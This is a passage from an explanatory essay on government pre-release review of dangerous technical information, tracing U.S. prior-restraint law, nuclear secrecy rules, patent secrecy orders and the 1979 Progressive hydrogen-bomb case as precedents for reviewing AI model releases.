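# Government review of dangerous technical information before release, from nuclear secrets to AI models

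## What it means to review information before release

In pre-release review, an outside body examines a paper, a computer program or an AI model before its maker releases it. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapon design, cryptography (the making and breaking of codes), research with dangerous pathogens and, most recently, AI models. In each case, someone, usually a scientist or a company with no wish to hurt anyone, wants to release technical knowledge that could help others cause harm on a large scale. The main questions are who may examine the material first and who, if anyone, may block its release. These powers are separate, so a reviewer may be entitled to read the material but not to block it.

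### Four powers and three kinds of release

The weakest power a government can hold over a release is to request an early look, which the owner may decline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that most initiatives to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties. A stronger power is to require notice. The owner must then tell the government or hand over a copy before release, but can go ahead even if officials object. Officials with still stronger powers can delay a release or, at the strongest, forbid it.

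In practice, delays, bans, requests and orders overlap. A delay with no time limit works as a ban, because news becomes outdated and competitors overtake an unreleased model. A request can work as an order if the person making it also regulates the company. American courts distinguish requests from coercion under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. The Congressional Research Service, in *Freedom of Speech* (2024), cites a Supreme Court ruling of that year in favour of the National Rifle Association. The association had accused a state official of coercing state-regulated companies to stop doing business with it, to punish its advocacy, and the Court held that this was a plausible First Amendment claim.

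It also matters what the owner releases. To use a text, such as a journal article, a reader must understand it, find materials and do the work. A working artefact, such as encryption software, functions for anyone who has it, including people who do not know how it works. Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, are another example, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. A third form of release is hosted access, in which people use a model through an app or a programming interface (API) while it stays on its developer's computers. The developer of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, might release all three by publishing a paper on how the model works, posting its weights for download and selling hosted access to it.

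The biggest difference is that a developer who finds people misusing a hosted model can refuse their requests, change the safeguards or switch the model off, whereas nobody can recall weights once they are out. Users can also get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats both facts as central to the problem of governing open models. Weights are therefore harder to review than hosted access. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment has to cover what the model could do after somebody has retrained it with bad intent, so the reviewer must also judge versions of the model that do not exist yet. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis by Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, lists the release of weights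 and the opening of API access as separate points at which a regulator could require approval.

Even so, refusing a release has drawbacks and may not be very effective. Open weights spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both among their benefits. It also puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. If that gap holds, a government that blocks one company's model will delay access to similar capabilities by only some months, unless it can block other releases too.

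### Why American courts distrust a ban in advance

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts treat prior restraints as much worse than later penalties, and most countries have no rule so strong. James Madison drew this contrast in the founding period, writing that the press in Great Britain was safe from advance censorship by the executive, whereas the American guarantee also bound the legislature. The American rule matters well beyond the United States because most of the leading AI developers and most of the case law are there.

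The idea of prior restraint comes from England, where printers once needed a licence. After that system ended, the jurist William Blackstone described the liberty of the press as the absence of "previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish what he liked, but he could be punished afterwards if it was criminal. The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged the objection that this definition protects too little, since a government that may punish harmless writing after publication doesn't need a censor. But the core of Blackstone's rule survived into American law.

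In 1927 a Minnesota prosecutor went to court against *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis, which had filled nine issues with antisemitic abuse and charges that the chief of police was in league with gangsters. A 1925 state law allowed a judge to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" paper as a public nuisance. Truth was a defence only if the publisher also showed good motives. The judge barred the publisher, J. M. Near, from producing such a paper again, on pain of a fine or up to a year in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the arrangement the essence of censorship and wrote that the proper remedy for abuses of the press was punishment after publication.

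Hughes allowed exceptions. In wartime, a government could prevent actual obstruction of recruiting, or the publication of the sailing dates of troop transports and the number and location of troops. The other exceptions were obscenity and incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. The wartime examples have shaped later arguments about dangerous information, but they fit technical knowledge poorly. A sailing date needs to be secret only until the ship arrives, whereas a weapon design stays dangerous for decades, so an order suppressing it has no natural end.

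The four dissenters in *Near* thought that the case involved no prior restraint. Justice Pierce Butler pointed out that no official had read the paper before it came out, and that the judge had acted only after nine issues had caused harm. His point is fair if prior restraint means licensing in the old English sense. The majority looked instead at the order's future effect, which was that Near would have had to satisfy a judge before publishing again.

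Timing matters because, when a prosecutor acts after publication, the public has seen the material and a jury can consider its actual effects. A judge who bans it beforehand has to predict those effects, usually from evidence that stays under seal. Anyone who disobeys the ban can be punished for contempt of court without a jury. The legal scholar Michael Meyerson, who defends the doctrine against prior restraint, reports that many respected commentators regard it as a "distinction without a difference", and the threat of ten years in prison can indeed silence a writer as surely as an injunction. Blackstone's approach of punishing publishers afterward instead of restraining them beforehand also assumes that society can absorb the harm. If dangerous technical information leads to an epidemic or a nuclear explosion, punishing the publisher will not undo it, so a ban in advance may be the only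 useful remedy.

The Supreme Court came closest to that problem in 1971, when the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The government lost *New York Times Co. v. United States* by six votes to three, four days after the argument. In an unsigned opinion of three paragraphs, the Court cited the "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying one, but did not explain what would have been enough.

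The widely quoted test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart believed the government was right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted against the government because he could not say that disclosing any of them "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher credit the phrase to the Court's unsigned opinion, which does not contain it. The mistake is understandable because the majority depended on Stewart's and White's votes, but it presents the view of two justices as a holding of the Court.

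Taken word by word, the test is very demanding for technical information. The damage from a weapon design may well be irreparable, but it is seldom immediate and hardly ever direct, because somebody has to build the weapon first. (A federal judge did find the test met in 1979, in a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.)

Two other members of the majority, Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas, would have allowed no restraint on the press at all. Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He applied this standard even to the temporary orders that had stopped the newspapers from publishing while the judges decided the case. Brennan also considered a peacetime exception for information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but he found nothing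 of the kind in these papers.

White's own opinion is the most useful to a government that wants to try again to block publication. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he was troubled that the president claimed the power to stop it without a statute. He confined his vote to cases where Congress had not passed an express and suitably limited one. He added that the newspapers might still face prosecution, and pointed to an existing law that makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes.

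### Licences, and what a licensing body must do

The Pentagon Papers orders applied to particular newspapers and particular documents. A licensing scheme is a standing rule that requires everyone in a line of business to get permission before release. Courts have been more willing to accept such schemes, provided that officials follow a strict procedure.

In the leading case, Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the Maryland State Board of Censors. The state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have licensed the film. Maryland's law gave the board no deadline. If the board refused a licence, the exhibitor had to go to court and prove it wrong, and could not show the film in the meantime. In the one reported case that recorded the timing, the first court ruling took four months and victory on appeal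 took six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in all three reported cases, but that is a small sample, and exhibitors presumably went to court over films they expected to win.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a board may well care less about free expression than an independent court does. He accepted that a state may demand to see every film in advance, but the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Until the judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing position, for the shortest fixed time compatible with a sound decision, and the final ruling must come promptly. In effect, the board could still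 require notice and briefly delay a film, but only a judge could forbid it.

In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Chicago's film licensing scheme because it did not guarantee a prompt decision, even though it required a court to set a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from *Freedman* and its successors: clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, access to court review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The requirement for clear standards comes from later cases on other kinds of permit, and it prevents officials from refusing whatever they dislike. A permit scheme that controls only when, where and how people speak, regardless of what they say, does not need *Freedman*'s procedural safeguards.

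A fast and fair procedure does not by itself entitle a government to license dangerous technical information. In a footnote to his Pentagon Papers opinion, Brennan himself said that *Freedman* did not apply, because the film cases concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, whereas nobody disputed that it protected the Pentagon Papers. The *Freedman* procedure sorts speech that the state may ban from speech that it may not, but it does not expand what the state may ban. A body that reviews scientific papers would still need some legal ground for saying that a given paper may be banned.

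Courts usually apply one of two tests to laws that restrict protected speech. Under strict scrutiny, which usually governs laws aimed at the content of speech, the government must prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to serve it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which usually governs content-neutral rules and limits on advertising, the government must show that its rule serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. National security counts as a compelling interest, but the Congressional Research Service notes that governments rarely pass strict scrutiny. Under either test, a government can lose because it lacks evidence that the harm is real rather than conjectural, and such evidence is hard to produce for a catastrophe that has not happened. The Service also notes that it is sometimes unclear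 how these tests fit with the separate presumption against prior restraints.

The doctrine also may not cover commercial speech such as advertising, according to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, and it does not bar a permanent injunction once a court has finally ruled that the speech is unprotected. It applies only to speech. An article clearly qualifies, but Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or the output of AI models does.

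## 1939–1978: Nuclear secrecy becomes law

Physicists were the first to withhold nuclear research for fear of its misuse, and no government had asked them to. In early 1939, weeks after the news that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, urged colleagues to stop publishing results that bore on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom throws out neutrons that split more atoms. The attempt failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard tried again in February 1940, holding back his own paper, and this time others followed. Later that year, editors of American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, which could only advise them on what to hold back. Mark and Scher quote Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard, as later remarking that secrecy "was started by physicists",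 not by generals or security officers.

The most important of the withheld papers reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the American measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. According to Arvin Quist, whom Mark and Scher cite, German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, but never obtained enough for key experiments. Quist infers that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

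Historians of the German project dispute how much the error mattered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities in the graphite. Army officials who knew of Hanle's work still judged that pure graphite would cost too much, and they expected to get heavy water from occupied Norway. In 1942 the German authorities also decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, which probably mattered more than the choice of moderator. The Americans' silence kept a useful correction from the Germans, but it's hard to show that it had any larger effect.

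### Restricted Data and the born-secret rule

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and imposed military secrecy on it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in them) and on using that material to generate power. The only exception was data the Commission had cleared for publication.

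This reversed the usual order of classification, in which information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Under the president's rules, the official may do so only if the government owns, produced or controls the information. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret until an official releases it. Because its definition depends on the subject and not on the author, it covers a private citizen's calculation at home as well as a weapons laboratory's report. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret", and as written it can cover even a discussion of material already in print.

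The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, which needed some of the data. Congress kept the definition but explicitly added weapon design to it. It also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously and release whatever it could without "undue risk" to defence and security. The Department of Energy now does this work. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the release, and the president settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

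Two provisions of the Atomic Energy Act enforce its secrecy rules. Under 42 U.S.C. 2274, a person who discloses Restricted Data, however they obtained it, faces up to life imprisonment if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to ten years if they only have "reason to believe" that somebody will use the data that way. The lesser offence threatens publishers, because they seldom intend harm but know that foreign governments can read what they publish. Under 42 U.S.C. 2280, the attorney general may ask a court for an injunction against anyone who has broken the Act or is about to. Justice White found this kind of express statute missing in the Pentagon Papers case.

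Congress did not, however, give private authors a way to submit a manuscript and get a ruling by a fixed date, as the Supreme Court later required of film censors. Authors must judge for themselves whether they are holding Restricted Data, usually without being allowed to see what the government counts as secret. The Department of Energy narrowed the problem in the late 1990s by requiring the secretary or deputy secretary to personally make any decision to classify privately produced work, in writing, and to publish a notice of the decision.

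In June 2001, the department issued such a notice for a process that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed to enrich uranium with lasers. This appears to be the only publicly known case in which it has classified a private party's work this way. No court reviewed the decision, and the only court test of the born-secret rule is still the 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

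### How the Patent Office reviews inventions

Patent law has a standing review procedure. A patent application must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make it, so the US government kept some applications secret during both world wars. By 1951, a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime secrecy orders and release the inventions. Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act, which made the system permanent, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a critical study of how the Act treats private inventors.

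Staff at the Patent and Trademark Office screen every application on receipt and refer sensitive ones to defence agencies, according to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023). IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports a court declaration in which a former commissioner of patents said that a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees do this work. The screeners use a classified list of sensitive subjects. The latest edition the public can read, from 1971, includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats, so a private inventor could hardly guess what might attract attention.

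For a private invention, the test gets stricter as the review goes on. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the commissioner lets the agencies inspect the application if disclosure "might" harm national security, but an agency may call for secrecy only if it concludes that disclosure "would". The commissioner must then issue the order and cannot overrule the agency. During the review, the Patent Office withholds publication until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. Applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so the review itself has little effect on most applicants.

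A secrecy order is a much heavier burden. While it lasts, the inventor gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. An inventor who does can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. Each order runs for a year, and the commissioner renews it whenever the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. In a declared national emergency, orders continue until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 lasted until the late 1970s, so regular yearly renewals did not begin until 1979. An inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce, but Nestor thinks an appeal is unlikely to succeed, since the applicant may never learn what the objection was.

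The Act also lets the inventor claim compensation, once the application is otherwise ready for approval, for damage caused by the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for more. Proving a loss is difficult when nobody has been allowed to buy the product, and a 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". One couple, the Damnjanovics, had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. They had also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech, but the court would not hear that claim because the Air Force had already lifted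 the order. If an inventor sues while an order is still in force, the government may invoke its privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

The yearly counts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which come from the Patent Office, show a sharp rise in new orders:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
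|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. At least 145 were of the mildest type, which restricts exports but lets the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business. For fiscal year 2025, *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of secrecy orders, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since, gives 102 new orders and 30 rescinded. Neither source is official, but their figures are consistent with the official total for 2024. Even in 2024, the government made only about one in 1,700 applications secret, based on around 600,000 applications a year.

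The low rate is a poor measure of how much dangerous knowledge the system catches, because it covers only people who apply for patents. Nestor quotes a director of the National Security Agency as saying that if one inventor who received an order had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

Agencies can also refuse to impose secrecy. An inventor, Farag, applied for a patent on a cheap way to separate the uranium isotope used in bombs, and asked the government to make his application secret. The Defense and Energy departments refused. He sued, and in 2007 a federal court ruled that he had no right to sue because the danger from someone reading the application was "too remote and generalized." The court was deciding who may sue, and the agencies may have thought the process would not work, so Nestor reads too much into the case in arguing that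 it casts doubt on every secrecy order.

### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", meaning whichever states might build nuclear weapons next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a government with modest resources could design a credible bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

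The three could use only published literature and unclassified technical help, including computing. They worked apart from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with their supervisors in writing, so that an expert's reaction could not give away the answer. They also needed security clearances because, according to a Livermore report in the National Security Archive, the born-secret rule would cover most of what they worked out from published sources.

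By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a final draft. They concluded that their fission bomb was credible without a test, but they could not say the same of a hydrogen bomb. A State Department notice described the design as workable. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, told them it would have made a bang "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima."

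That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because government reviewers blacked out the passages that would settle whether the design worked (Wellerstein 2012, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). In the unredacted parts of its critique, the laboratory wrote that its calculations disagreed with the designers' figures and that their confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. In records released since then, officials call the experiment a success, but the technical basis for that judgement is still secret.

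Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and said that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He thought blueprints conveyed much less than people imagined, because so much of the skill in weapons work comes from practice. But the three knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not.

The experiment suggests that secrecy about design is a weak barrier against a state that can recruit good physicists. Such a state still has to obtain the fissile material. The Livermore report estimated that the plants to make plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff, and it called plutonium the weapon's major expense. A government that controls reactors, enrichment plants and stocks of uranium and plutonium can therefore stop a builder who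 already has a good design. Secrecy probably matters more against a small group that has stolen or bought the material and still has to work out how to build a weapon. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

### Why secrecy suited nuclear weapons, and what it cost

Few governments could afford a nuclear weapons programme, and all of them needed a scarce material that takes large plants to produce. Secrecy therefore only had to slow them down, in combination with other controls. The US government also knew more about the subject than almost any private author, so its experts could check an article against tested designs. Even then, an official who objects to a passage may confirm that it is right. Livermore tried to avoid this problem by putting everything in writing.

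Mark and Scher, who treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, note that only nine states are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having one. They claim only that the secrecy rules may have contributed indirectly to this limited spread. The same record would be just as likely if controls on fissile material were almost entirely responsible for it, and nobody has found a good way to separate the effects of secrecy from those of material controls.

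The first objection to the regime is its breadth. "All data" on producing fissile material or using it for power covers a great deal of civilian science, and authors have to guess at its limits. Officials who review old documents also tend to withhold too much. In the Livermore records, the Department of Energy deleted the list of published works that the physicists had read. It also deleted from one report what was probably an account of why they chose their type of bomb, though it had released the reasons in another. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the deletions but agrees that weapon design deserves special protection.

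Secrecy also kept voters out of decisions about the weapons. In *Born Secret*, the physicists DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) accept that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous technology, but object to how the government used it in 1949, when officials debated in private whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed developing it, and Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing". The advisers' report stayed classified until 1974, more than twenty years after the first American hydrogen bomb test. Keeping the debate secret was supposed to stop Soviet scientists from getting the idea, but they arrived at it independently. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that an open debate might have delayed the weapon and left time for an international ban. Nobody can test that, and Stalin's government might well have gone ahead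 anyway.

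## 1979: A court stops an article on the hydrogen bomb

The born-secret rule had been law for 33 years when the government asked a court to enforce it against a magazine. The magazine was *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb mainly kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In 1978 they hired Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force officer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses.

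Morland campaigned for nuclear disarmament and went looking for the secret in order to publish it. He and the editors also hoped for a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. By his own account (Morland, 2005), he began with a student's guess and two encyclopedias. On a $500 travel allowance, he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He also interviewed five prominent experts, but none both knew the secret and wanted to help. His breakthrough came at Los Alamos in November 1978, when a veteran of the wartime bomb project remarked on something missing from an encyclopedia drawing.

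In February 1979 the magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers, including DeVolpi and colleagues, who later gave evidence in its support. Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article and, when they refused, gave the draft to the Department of Energy.

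On 27 February the editors themselves sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical facts. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine answered on 7 March that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day to have about a fifth of the text deleted. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren, sitting in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order. He said he would want to think long and hard before giving "the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda.

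At the full hearing on 26 March, Warren first offered mediation. A panel of two weapons scientists and two media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge, would have had ten days to help the parties agree on deletions. The parties did not accept, so he issued a preliminary injunction, to last until a final decision in the case. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

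### Judge Warren's reasons

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists, and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he was concerned that it could help a medium-sized country avoid false starts. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test, and he thought that even delaying another country's development of it could matter a great deal.

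Warren distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers partly because the Papers covered events three to twenty years old. He also said the government had shown no convincing harm from them beyond embarrassment. That misreads the Pentagon Papers case, since Justices Stewart and White both accepted that some of the disclosures would be damaging. Warren's better point was that this time the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

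Warren held, without giving reasons, that the Act's words "communicates, transmits or discloses" cover publication in a magazine. Three days earlier, Goodale (1979), a lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, had argued in *'Born Classified'* that they do not. He pointed out that the Espionage Act has similar wording and uses "publish" separately in some sections. In the Pentagon Papers case, the trial judge had concluded from the Espionage Act's history that "communicate" did not include publishing. If the same is true of the Atomic Energy Act, its injunction clause does not cover publication in magazines. The question mattered less because Warren also ruled that the danger would justify an injunction even without a statute.

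Warren also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, had told the court much the same about supporters of a ban on nuclear tests. Morland answered that officials dominate the debate because everyone assumes they know things outsiders cannot. He wanted to show that an ordinary citizen could find out even the most famous secret, and for that his details had to be right. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that the public relies on independent experts, who do need to understand the weapons, though before the lawsuit they themselves had thought Morland could make his case with far less detail. Warren was probably right that most readers did not need the details, but the First Amendment does not normally require speakers to prove that the public needs what they say.

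Warren relied most heavily on comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk" and likened the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, one of the exceptions in *Near v. Minnesota*. He also found that the case met Justice Stewart's test, although he thought another government would first need a large industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb.

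### What the scientists swore

Warren had to decide mostly from written statements. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked him to appoint independent experts, but he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had.

The magazine printed excerpts from both sides' statements in May as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, swore that publication would irreparably harm national security, but acknowledged that he lacked the training to judge the article and was relying on others. One of them, Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist who advised the government, stated that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons, and that a country would normally need substantial time and resources to work it out. The statement that most impressed Warren came from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led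 the theoretical work on the wartime bomb. Bethe believed that publication would "substantially hasten" the weapon's development in other countries.

For the defence, Theodore Postol, a physicist with no experience of weapons research, swore that a competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions in hours from a published encyclopedia diagram. Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, also thought the ideas could be deduced from open sources. The government could not dismiss Kidder as an outsider, because he had once held major responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs.

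Five other defence witnesses, all physicists, could not legally read the article, so they could say only what physicists in general knew. The Justice Department had refused clearances to three of them, and the other two had declined clearance on principle. Kosta Tsipis of MIT swore for the defence that the article was nowhere near enough to build a bomb, but he also thought it could shorten the time a country would need.

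The two sides' witnesses therefore disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. They differed on how much time the article would save and whether it would save a competent team any. According to a government affidavit, the countries that already had hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to get there from a fission explosion. Warren found that publication could "materially reduce" the time for "certain countries", but he didn't say by how much or which countries he meant.

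### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

Because Morland said he had worked from open sources, the government argued that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. Warren agreed that the author's skill mattered, since Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant and guess correctly where they ran out. Warren compared this with the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The government's argument has some force, because scattered hints, some of them wrong, are less useful to a weapons programme than one account in which someone has already sorted them.

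Goodale objected that every invention is a combination of known facts, so the rule would turn any new idea about nuclear weapons into government property. The defence quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had ruled in an espionage case that condensing and rearranging public information does not give a foreign country the kind of advantage the law forbids.

DeVolpi and colleagues made a more practical objection. A summary saves time only if its readers can trust it, and the physicists thought an amateur's unconfirmed sketch would be almost useless to another state. The lawsuit confirmed the sketch. In a sealed memorandum, the government admitted that its case showed the disputed passages to be essentially correct, and Rosengren's affidavit had already made this public. The physicists complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, whose committee passed it to the Department of Energy, which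 classified it. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, seven newspapers then printed the letter.

In May an ACLU researcher found a 1956 weapons report on an open shelf of the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. The government had declassified it by mistake. A second report had become public through the same error, and both sides agreed that it contained all three concepts the government called the essential secret. Visitors could have read the reports for several years before librarians removed them.

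The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused in June, in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), holding that officials' accidental release of the reports had not put them into the public domain. He also found the newspaper and magazine articles that the defence produced too vague and speculative to reveal the secret.

Warren called it "a matter of conjecture" whether foreign scientists or spies had obtained the reports. He kept the injunction because nobody had shown that it no longer worked. Although a party that wants an order lifted usually has to show what has changed, the government had the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, and it could not show that it still had a secret to protect.

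The court's secrecy made it harder for the magazine to defend itself. Morland and the editors had chosen not to seek clearances, so they could not read the sealed papers that their lawyers had seen. Morland did not learn what the three concepts were until September. The editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that the order barred him from saying whether a newspaper article on the subject was accurate, although his side had submitted the article as evidence.

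### A catastrophe without a probability

Warren's comparison of the two mistakes is incomplete. The expected harm from publishing is the harm of a nuclear attack multiplied by how much publication raises its probability. For publication to raise it much, a government that did not already know the ideas would have to find the article, believe it, decide to build the weapon and finish sooner as a result. It would then have to use the bomb, or at least make a war more likely by having it.

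Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If publication made the attack more likely by one chance in 10,000, the expected loss would be 100 lives, and delaying a magazine article would seem minor by comparison. If the increase was one in ten billion, the expected loss would be a ten-thousandth of a life. Warren's findings don't indicate which figure is closer to the truth. Without some estimate of the increase, the same argument would justify suppressing anything with a conceivable link to nuclear war, including the encyclopedias.

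The best attempt at an estimate was in private letters that Bethe and Kidder exchanged from April to July 1979, which never reached the court. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains the full set. Kidder argued that any government seriously interested in the hydrogen bomb would set up a competent study group to search the published research on fusion energy. He put the chance that the group would miss the relevant articles at "nil", and the chance that it would then fail to deduce the secret at nil too.

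Bethe doubted that anyone would put the articles together, since the most creative scientists "do not usually read very much". His best evidence was France, which had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb. By his count, France took ten years to build one after its first atomic bomb. (It took eight years; he dated the first French atomic test two years too early.) He was most worried about South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea on their own. He also feared that a government with no plans for nuclear weapons might change its mind if the hydrogen bomb looked easy to build.

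Kidder replied that the French delay could have had other causes, and that France had lacked material published since 1976. He added that a country would need a series of test explosions, at least one of them very large, and would risk sanctions or even military attack. Those obstacles would deter a government more than a gap in its knowledge. Bethe accepted that the weapon was hard to build but believed in "defense in depth", with secrecy as the first line. In a last handwritten note, he told Kidder that Kidder was right about two of the published items but wrong about France. Bethe conceded only that those two items revealed more than he had thought, though Kidder took the note as surrender.

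Even this exchange produced no usable number. Kidder's "nil" depends on how competent the study group is, and France is a single case. Neither man estimated how likely a new hydrogen bomb was to be used.

A defender of the injunction can reply that no court will ever have such a number. In the Pentagon Papers case, lawyers for the New York Times had argued that the probability of disaster must be "very high, near to certainty". Under that standard, a government could not stop a publication that had one chance in a hundred of killing millions. Disclosure is also harder to undo than delay, because published information can't be made secret again. *The New York Times* was sympathetic at first. On 11 March it called a week or two of restraint on a monthly magazine "a tolerable price", but two weeks later it had turned against the government.

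This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, and it makes a reasonable case for the first two weeks, but it is a much weaker defence of six months. Even if a precise probability was unavailable, Warren could have asked for a rough one, but he had turned down the independent experts who might have provided it. The library discovery should also have lowered any estimate he had in mind, because an injunction cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway through other sources.

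### The appeal and the government's retreat

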